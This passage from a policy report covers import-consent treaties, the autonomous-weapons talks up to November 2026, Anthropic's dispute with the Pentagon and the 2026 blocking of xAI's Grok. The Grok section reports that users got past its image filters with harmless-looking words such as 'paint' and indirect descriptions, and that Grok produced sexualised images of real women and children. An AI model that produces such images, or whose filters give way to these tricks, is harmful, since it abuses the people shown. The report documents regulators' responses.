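UNITAR's *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024* (2024) estimates that 5.1 million tonnes of used electronics and electronic waste cross borders worldwide each year, and that 65% of this trade is uncontrolled. Customs codes do not distinguish new equipment from used, and fewer than half of the Basel Convention's members filed a report on their waste trade in 2022. Enforcement happens occasionally. Waste Management World's *The amount of discarded EEE is growing worldwide* mentions a January 2023 case in which smugglers had sent 331 containers of electronic waste from the Canary Islands.

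Ghana and Switzerland persuaded the Basel Convention's members in 2022 to tighten the rules on electronic waste. Since January 2025, all such waste has needed prior consent, whether or not it is hazardous. Exporters can no longer avoid the consent requirement by arguing that a broken device is harmless, but they can still try to avoid it by claiming that the device works.

### The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety

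African negotiators took the idea of consent before import into the talks on genetically modified crops that began in 1996 under the UN's biodiversity treaty. American farmers had just started planting these crops on a large scale. Most African governments had no laws on the crops and few scientists who could assess them, and feared that foreign companies would test or sell seeds in their countries without telling anyone.

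The African Group and most other developing countries negotiated as the Like-Minded Group, with the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher as their spokesman. They wanted consent to cover every modified organism and its products, and companies to be liable for damage. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, the main crop exporters, formed the Miami Group. The first three grew about 99% of the world's modified crops in 1999. In February 1999, in Cartagena, Colombia, the Miami Group rejected a compromise that nearly everyone else would accept, and the talks collapsed. Governments reached agreement in Montreal in January 2000, and the protocol took effect in September 2003.

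The core of the protocol is "advance informed agreement". Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing government and describe the organism, how its developer altered it and what is known about its risks. The importing government may require the exporter to carry out or pay for a risk assessment. It may refuse the shipment even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain, and its silence does not count as consent.

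The Miami Group's price was a much weaker procedure for bulk grain.

| | Seed for planting | Grain for food, animal feed or processing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Exporter writes to the importing government | A government that approves the crop at home posts a notice in a shared database within 15 days |
| Consent | Necessary before the first shipment | Only if the importing country's own rules demand it |
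| Time to decide | 90 days to acknowledge the notice, 270 to decide | Set by the importing country; at most 270 days for a developing country without its own law that opts to assess the risk |
| Shipping papers | Identify the modified organism | State that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms |

Grain made up most of the trade, so excluding it kept the exporters' main business out of the consent procedure. The African Group also failed to get processed products such as flour and oil included, because the protocol covers only living organisms. The protocol largely excludes medicines for people too. Governments postponed rules on liability, and a supplementary agreement on it took effect only in 2018.

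Uruguay is the only Miami Group country that has joined the protocol, but seed companies from non-member countries must still obey the laws of the countries where they want to sell. The protocol's main achievement was giving importing governments a model for such laws and an answer to the charge of blocking trade without reason. It changed how seed companies entered new markets much more than which crops they developed.

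### European and Japanese buyers

Customers in rich countries had more influence over which crops the companies sold. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in 1998 and did not resume until 2004. American maize exports to Europe, once worth up to $300 million a year, almost stopped because shippers could not keep unapproved varieties out of their cargoes. American farmers kept planting modified maize because they sold most of their crop at home.

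Importers had more influence over modified wheat. Monsanto, then the leading developer of modified crops, had created a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup. North American farmers export a large share of their wheat, and Japanese millers said they would not buy the modified kind. The Canadian Wheat Board reported that customers for more than 80% of its wheat wanted a guarantee that it was unmodified. In May 2004 Monsanto shelved the product everywhere. No African government had as much effect on a crop, because African countries bought too little from the exporters.

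European demand also influenced African governments. Several refused modified crops partly because they worried that planting them would reduce their food sales to Europe.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize that included modified varieties, and in August President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it poison. Americans had been eating the same maize for years without evidence of harm. Zambian officials replied that nobody had studied people who ate maize at almost every meal. They also expected farmers to plant some of the kernels, which could then cross with local maize and endanger exports to Europe.

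Zambia sent scientists to the United States, Europe and South Africa and confirmed its refusal in October. The World Food Programme, the UN agency distributing the aid, had to remove maize already in the country and look for other supplies. Food arrived late or in short supply in some districts, but the mass starvation many feared did not happen, and the next harvest was good.

Zimbabwe, Mozambique and other countries accepted modified maize as food aid on condition that it was milled first, which let people eat it but kept it from being planted and so removed the risk to local crops. Southern African governments recommended milling or sterilising such aid in 2003, and the World Food Programme made it formal policy to follow each recipient's rules. African refusals changed how donors delivered modified grain, but American farmers kept growing the same crops. The Cartagena Protocol contributed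 little to this change, since it was not yet in force and would not have required consent for maize sent as food.

### Seeds engineered to be sterile

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make a crop produce sterile seeds. The company would treat seed with a chemical before selling it, which would switch on inserted genes that killed the embryos in the next generation of seeds. The farmer would get a normal harvest but could not replant any of it. Campaigners called the method "Terminator". In much of Africa and Asia, where farmers commonly save seed, it looked like a way of forcing them to buy new seed every season.

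Monsanto agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land two months later and became the main target of the protests. India said it would keep the technology out, and an international network of crop research centres refused to use it. African delegates at UN talks on plant genetic resources issued a joint statement against Monsanto's advertising, which presented its crops as an answer to hunger. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, wrote to Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, promising not to commercialise sterile seeds.

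African governments contributed a small part of this pressure. Conway had urged the company's directors in person to give up the technology, and Monsanto badly needed to repair its reputation with European consumers. Monsanto also gave up little by making the promise, because the method was years away from working in a field and patents and contracts already stopped many farmers from replanting its seed.

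Developing countries had more influence over what came next. In May 2000, members of the biodiversity treaty recommended that governments approve no field tests of these sterile seeds until there was adequate scientific evidence. Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried to replace this moratorium with case-by-case assessment in 2006 and failed. Monsanto had meanwhile narrowed its promise to food crops, and it completed its purchase of Delta and Pine Land in 2007. No company has sold the seeds. The moratorium is not binding, but Brazil and India have passed laws against the technology, so a company that developed it would lose two of its largest potential markets.

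### What import controls cost the importer

Critics say such controls hurt the countries they are meant to protect. *Trashing Free Trade*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, argues that controls on waste cut developing countries off from useful materials and so from the growth that pays for environmental protection. Yang argues more carefully that discarded electronics and batteries contain copper, lead and gold that factories in India or South Africa need, and that a regulated trade could send waste to countries able to treat it safely.

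The potential harm from restrictions is greater for crops. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler et al., 2017) estimates that each year of delay in approving a pest-resistant cowpea cost Nigeria at least $33 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The death toll depends heavily on the assumptions used, but even the low estimate is serious.

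Defenders reply that the right to consent lets a country accept imports as well as refuse them. Nigeria approved a genetically modified cowpea in 2019, and the Basel rules allow trade in working equipment. This answers the objection to consent in principle, and it counts against blanket bans such as Bamako's when a country could treat the waste safely. The reply is less convincing for a government that cannot judge what it is offered, because it will tend to refuse everything or let everything in, and either can do harm.

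### What consent before import needs in order to work

Consent rules work best when the product is a physical object that must cross a border in quantities that are hard to hide. Seeds are hard to control because a few sacks can start a crop. Brazil barred modified soybeans in the late 1990s, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina and planted so much that the government legalised the harvest in 2003. An AI model that people use over the internet is even harder to stop because no cargo crosses the border.

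The shipment must also pass through a customs point where officials can hold it, and its papers must show them what to look for. Lagos has ports, but a refrigerator inside a van may not appear on any cargo list. The Mail & Guardian names Durban, Bizerte and Lagos as ports through which electronic waste still evades both the Basel and Bamako conventions.

Finally, someone must be able to test the product. At Koko, Nigeria needed American and British specialists to identify what was in the drums. A laboratory can detect a modified crop quite easily if it knows which genetic sequence to look for, and the European Union makes companies supply a detection method before it approves their crops for food. In 2002 Zambia had neither such a rule nor a laboratory equipped to run the tests.

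## Autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that attack. Whoever launches it knows roughly where it will go and what kind of object it will look for, but not exactly what it will hit or when. States without AI labs have sought a treaty on such weapons for more than a decade, longer than they have campaigned against any other use of AI. Border controls do little to limit these weapons, because the same drone can be autonomous or remote-controlled depending on its software.

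Talks on autonomous weapons began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus forum that supporters of a landmine ban had given up on in 1996. Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and that November the CCW's members agreed to discuss these weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

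At the 2021 review conference the members could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Two years later they asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair then circulated a draft and revised it after each session, and in September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

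### Banned and restricted systems

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description covers a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, but not one whose pilot picks out a tank on a screen, even if software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres after the enemy jams the radio link.

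Most governments that want a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the best-known version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would limit the others' targets, how long they operate, the area they cover and the presence of civilians, and require that a person be able to step in. Under these rules, a navy could keep using a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but no military could use a drone that targets people by their body heat.

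Governments disagree about how much a ban should add to existing law. The experts' 2025 drafts would prohibit systems that an army cannot use in line with the laws of war, but using those is already illegal. A ban on systems that target people would be new. China called in 2022 for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them by features including having no way to be switched off and learning to act beyond human expectations. Few generals want a weapon like that, so China can support such a ban without giving anything up.

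### Regional declarations and UN votes

While the Geneva talks stalled, governments elsewhere took up the issue. In February 2023 Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948, hosted more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states in Belén. They issued a communiqué calling for states to urgently negotiate a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. A guide for diplomats from the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, lists the declarations that followed. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) signed its own in September 2023, and West African states meeting in Sierra Leone adopted the Freetown Communiqué in April 2024. The African Union issued a communiqué on AI and security in 2026.

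These declarations are not binding, but they gave small delegations an agreed position to repeat in New York and Geneva. Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Austria, which had each hosted a conference, also kept working together and were among the 21 sponsors of the UN General Assembly draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does.

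| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Supporters kept a large majority while asking for more. The 2023 resolution requested a report on governments' views. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the full Assembly to hold informal talks in New York, although opponents of any discussion outside the CCW got the talks cut to two days, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to complete its draft with a view to future negotiation (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee approved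 a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against those in 2025 and 2026. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause of this shift than the resolutions' stronger wording, which may have contributed but was still mild in 2025. China abstained in 2023 and has never voted against any of the resolutions.

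About 130 countries now say they support a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at a third of all states, and this is twice that number. But the supporters do not include the critical states, those that build the most advanced autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August, calling the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

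In October, seven states that host no frontier developer (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW, before the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. They left the question of which weapons to ban to negotiations based on the experts' text. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

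The United States wanted voluntary norms instead of treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections, according to the legal news site Jurist. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. By midweek, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed meetings. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording in dispute. On Friday the chair tried a "framework protocol", an idea that few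 delegates understood, and then a document with both binding and non-binding provisions.

At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", saying it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. An hour and a half later, both phrases were gone. The conference decided that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only when the drafting ends whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

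Reactions to the mandate differed sharply. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, while campaigners complained that it was the lowest common denominator. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

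The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one. It lets the experts draft a whole instrument, rather than only its elements, and sets an end date. But the experts still work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the draft in any session, and again in 2028 when members choose its legal form. The seven states asked for a treaty text within a year, but they may instead get a set of guidelines after two years.

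### Staying in Geneva or leaving

States that want binding rules now have to decide whether to keep working in the CCW or make a treaty elsewhere. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the conference failed (Al-Monitor, 2026). Løvold concludes that they will have to pursue one.

Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW can be quick. The landmine and cluster munition treaties each took less than a year and a half once governments had moved the talks out of it. If supporters started in 2027, they could probably finish in 2028, when the Geneva group is due only to report. Their text could also ban weapons that target people, a ban that the United States and Russia would never accept in talks that require consensus.

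They might lose many supporters if they left the CCW. The 163 governments that voted in October asked the CCW to negotiate, which doesn't mean they would agree to leave it. A CCW (2025) working paper lists France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Finland among the states behind Brazil's joint position. Finland has since left the Mine Ban Treaty, and would think hard before giving up a weapon that could make up for having fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukraine has more recent experience of drone warfare than any other supporter of Western rules, and has strong reasons not to rule these weapons out.

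The CCW itself has a less familiar route. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 a majority of members can require a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. The convention has 128 members, so a majority is 65, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. However, some of the 66 may have meant negotiation by consensus and might not vote to force a conference on the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would argue that they still had a veto.

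Whichever route they choose, supporters would do well to decide first what they want from the states that stay out. A treaty among countries with few autonomous weapons could still restrict exports, parts and investment, but it would need to define clearly which weapons it covers. Unlike landmines, these weapons are hard for buyers and banks to recognise, because a photograph of a drone does not show whether it needs human approval to strike.

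Delay is harmful too. ABC News reports that armed drones that can strike without a human decision have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. Campaigners cite reports of civilian deaths from such weapons in Ukraine. The longer armies train with these weapons, the more they would have to give up under a ban.

### American policy since 2012

The Pentagon issued the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, before the campaign began. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain systems before development and again before use. It does not ban any category of weapon or require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the human judgment standard.

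The coalition may have helped prompt the political declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States published a month later, in February 2023, as pressure for a treaty grew. More than 50 governments eventually endorsed the declaration, which let Washington show concern without accepting legally binding limits. The diplomacy did not slow procurement. That August, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

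Since then even voluntary commitments have lost support. In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. It quotes Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive at the Pentagon, warning that the UN negotiations could become disconnected from what is happening on the ground. His warning fairly describes the last two years, though the military powers caused much of the disconnection by refusing to negotiate.

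Lex International also named Russia, Israel and India as opponents in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. There is no sign that any of the three has given up or delayed an autonomous weapon because of the talks. If the campaign has changed what any producer does, that producer is more likely to be a company than a state.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic a few days to accept them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

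President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, and the Pentagon had not publicly applied it to an American company before.

The contract brought in at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The designation was a much greater threat because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in sales. It kept its two limits anyway, which is stronger evidence of commitment than any safety pledge that required no sacrifice from a developer.

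Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California suspended one designation in March, and in August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

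That reasoning should worry any state that hopes developers will restrict dangerous uses of their models. A company can enforce a limit only if it can monitor how its model is used, refuse to supply it or withdraw it, and the appeals court allowed the government to treat such control as a danger.

Amodei gave his reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He said today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He did not mention the United Nations, the CCW or the 130 governments that want a treaty.

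His argument also differs from theirs because it is based on reliability. Many supporters of a ban hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. His objection will no longer apply once the models are reliable enough, and Anthropic's models are improving fast. The coalition therefore cannot claim credit for the company's stand. It may have helped indirectly, since campaigners had spent years making the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" familiar and giving it a bad reputation. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, which suggests that this reputation matters to the people developers most want to hire.

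### What other developers allow

Most frontier developers once had a broader restriction on military use than Anthropic's, and have since relaxed it.

| Developer | Earlier rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | From 2018, no AI for weapons | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | No military use of its models | Removed the general ban in January 2024; accepted classified Pentagon work in February 2026 |
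| Meta | Llama licence bars military use | Exempted US agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and later some allies |
| xAI | No comparable public pledge | Accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Early licences barred military use | Released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence without that limit |

Google's 2018 pledge not to work on weapons is the best example of campaigners influencing a developer. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video. Academics from the treaty campaign organised an open letter supporting the employees and asking Google to back a ban on autonomous weapons. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons work. Most of the pressure came from employees, and hardly any came from governments.

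Google dropped the pledge in 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing global competition for AI leadership and saying that democracies should lead. In 2018 Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind signed a Future of Life Institute pledge never to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. But in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands. These companies promised restraint because of stigma when military AI was a small business, but stigma was not enough to keep them to it once governments were offering large contracts and calling the work patriotic.

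OpenAI's agreement is harder to classify. Hours after Anthropic's refusal, the company announced that its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published limits this to cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so the clause adds little to the military's existing obligations. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them off the drones themselves. This limit is more useful because it does not depend on how the Pentagon reads its own policy, though a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a drone.

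When a contract permits every lawful use of a model, the law is the only outer limit on what the military may do with it. If the United States accepted a binding rule on autonomous weapons, the rule would therefore apply to all such contracts at once, and no company would have to resist its own government. The American delegation in Geneva is opposing such a rule.

No such contract covers models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on one of Meta's Llama models while its licence still prohibited military use. States that support a treaty also have their own companies to consider. France and Germany both backed Brazil's joint position in 2025. Earlier that year, the French developer Mistral had announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of attack drones, to build AI models for defence.

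## The blocking of the Grok chatbot in 2026

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the American developer xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia acted 17 days after the feature used for most of the abuse appeared, whereas talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for thirteen years. xAI promised changes, and all three governments had begun restoring access by early February, but months later users could still make some of these images.

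### From the edit button to the first restrictions

People can use Grok through its own app and website, through a chat window inside the social network X, or by tagging @Grok in a conversation on X. The @Grok account replies in the thread, where others can see it. xAI and X were sister companies under Elon Musk, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired both in February 2026.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the most detailed chronology. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users found that harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" got past the filters, and had @Grok turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok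 produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

Governments first wrote to X. On 2 January India ordered the company to review Grok's technical design and governance, according to LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, TechNode Global (2026) reported. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting offensive images. The regulator objected that this did not address risks in the tool's design, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

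xAI made its first technical changes on 8 January. It set the @Grok account to refuse requests for sexualised images of identifiable people, and it stopped X users without a paid subscription from generating images through that account. It did not extend the refusals to the chat window and the standalone app until 14 January. The subscription rule angered governments further. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "insulting" that people could still use the service if they paid, according to Michigan Public (2026).

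### Three blocks in a week

On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026). Malaysia blocked it a day later but left the rest of X available, according to Bernama. The Philippines followed on 16 January.

*Grok* (Trajano, 2026) attributes this speed partly to experience. All three governments had previously blocked or restricted platforms over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and technical means.

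| Country | Blocked | Access restored | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | From about 1 February, on conditions | Stronger safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies, a procedure for incidents |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Additional safety measures and compliance with Malaysian law |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | No image manipulation that could create deepfakes, and no pornography |

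The Philippines obtained the broadest promise. A cybercrime official said Grok would no longer allow "any content manipulation", according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Taken literally, that would have ended all photo editing. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reported that the change was for the local market, and xAI kept image editing elsewhere. Philippine officials later said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. They would keep monitoring how well xAI followed its own rules, according to Darang's *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions* (2026).

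Malaysia lifted its restriction two days after X gave assurances about Grok at a meeting, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026). Indonesia waited longest and kept the most leverage. It treated X's written plan as the start of supervision and said it would block Grok again if it found violations, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. But none of the three governments announced a measurable standard, such as the share of test requests that Grok had to refuse. Without one, a regulator would struggle to show that the company has broken its commitments.

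### Brazil's orders

Brazil left Grok online and used its existing laws instead. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports that in early January the governing Workers' Party, the congresswoman Érika Hilton and the consumer group Idec asked federal prosecutors to investigate and suspend Grok. On 20 January the prosecutors, the data protection authority (ANPD) and the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) responded with a joint recommendation to X's Brazilian company.

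MPF, Senacon and ANPD recommended that X immediately stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent. The recommendation covered every version and subscription plan of Grok. It gave X 30 days to set up a procedure for finding and deleting such images already on its network.

The agencies relied on laws about children, consumers and personal data. Brazilian law has traditionally shielded platforms from liability for what other people post. The agencies anticipated this defence and called X a co-author, because Grok makes the image together with the user. They also argued that offering a tool that made such images could amount to misleading advertising, because X's own rules prohibit them.

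Idec had wanted a suspension and compared the recommendation to sending "a polite letter to a forest fire".

X answered on 27 January that X Brasil, its American parent and xAI were separate legal entities. X Brasil said it could not technically or legally intervene in how the platform worked, and that @Grok was an account like any other. It also reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts. Brazilian courts had rejected the separate-entities argument before. In 2024, the Supreme Court suspended X throughout Brazil for defying its orders and made Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, pay X's fines.

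On 11 February the three agencies concluded that X had provided no evidence that its measures worked, and that Grok still produced the images in their preliminary tests. ANPD and Senacon ordered X to prevent the images immediately and to document the results within five business days. The prosecutors demanded monthly reports on the number of deleted posts and suspended accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026). The agencies threatened fines and legal action if X did not comply.

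No fine or court judgment against X over Grok appears to have followed. In August, however, X Brasil (2026) took responsibility for Grok in another setting by filing a plan with Brazil's electoral court to protect the coming election. The plan covers both the social network and the chatbot. Electoral rules required the filing, so X Brasil did not concede its earlier argument that it cannot influence Grok, but the plan is hard to reconcile with that argument.

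Two presidential decrees of May 2026 also gave ANPD new authority to regulate, inspect and punish, and in August it was monitoring providers of AI applications under them (ANPD, 2026). It is unclear how much the Grok affair contributed to the decrees.

### Filters, subscriptions and borders

xAI changed the filters around the model and the rules on who could use it. In its submissions to Canada, the company described refusing certain requests, refining the classifiers that screen prompts and images, and improving the detection of minors. By June it had also stopped people without a paid subscription from making images in the standalone app's main image tool, and limited how many they could make in its chat. It did not describe retraining the image model itself, which presumably can still produce the same pictures if a request gets past the filters.

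A filter is quick to install, which helps explain how xAI could respond within days. A company can also easily loosen it later, or apply it only in some countries.

X gave different governments different accounts of where the changes applied:

- In mid-January it said publicly that Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).
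- It told Canada that the refusals had covered all users of every version since 14 January.
- It told Brazil that a comprehensive worldwide block on non-consensual images of real people had begun only on 20 January.

These accounts may be partly compatible. X's public statement in January combined a worldwide ban on having @Grok edit real people into revealing clothes with a country-by-country block on generating such pictures from scratch. The main restriction was therefore most likely worldwide, while some stricter ones were local. People in countries that had made no demands received some protection, but they had no regulator checking whether it worked.

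### What testers found afterwards

AI Forensics, another non-profit group, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the proportion in its samples had fallen to nearly 10%. This suggests the first restrictions had a large effect on Grok's output, although public interest in the trend may also have faded.

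The results were much worse when testers deliberately sought forbidden images. In mid- and late January, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Dias reports that Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. Some of these attempts came a week after the worldwide block that X had described to Brazil.

In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, including at least one showing a member of the US Congress, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) explains that users were getting around the filters by describing scenes indirectly.

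Canada's privacy commissioner published the fullest official assessment on 11 June, finding that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's images without valid consent. The companies replied that the users who typed the requests were responsible, but the commissioner held the companies accountable because they had built the tool and ran it commercially.

The commissioner also called the companies' response insufficient. They had started their crisis procedure on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce technical measures. X said that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but it gave no baseline. If the baseline was close to the outside estimates, half would still be a very large number of images. xAI supplied no figures on how effective the measures were in the standalone app.

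The commissioner recommended suspending Grok's image tool on all the companies' products until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies agreed to yearly audits by an independent third party and to quarterly reports with statistics, but they refused the suspension, so the commissioner left the complaint unresolved. That they accepted filters, audits and reporting but not even a temporary loss of the product roughly indicates how far they would go.

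### Who deserves the credit

The restrictions of 8 January came two days before Indonesia blocked Grok, so the blocks did not cause them. The restrictions followed letters from India and Malaysia, statements by European politicians and heavy press coverage. India never blocked Grok, but by 11 January X had admitted its mistake to the Indian government and blocked about 3,500 items, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

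The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have influenced the wider restrictions of 14 January, but X also came under pressure in the US and Britain in the same few days. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. On 12 January Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. A *Guardian* report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* says the company went further than the subscription rule under pressure from European regulators.

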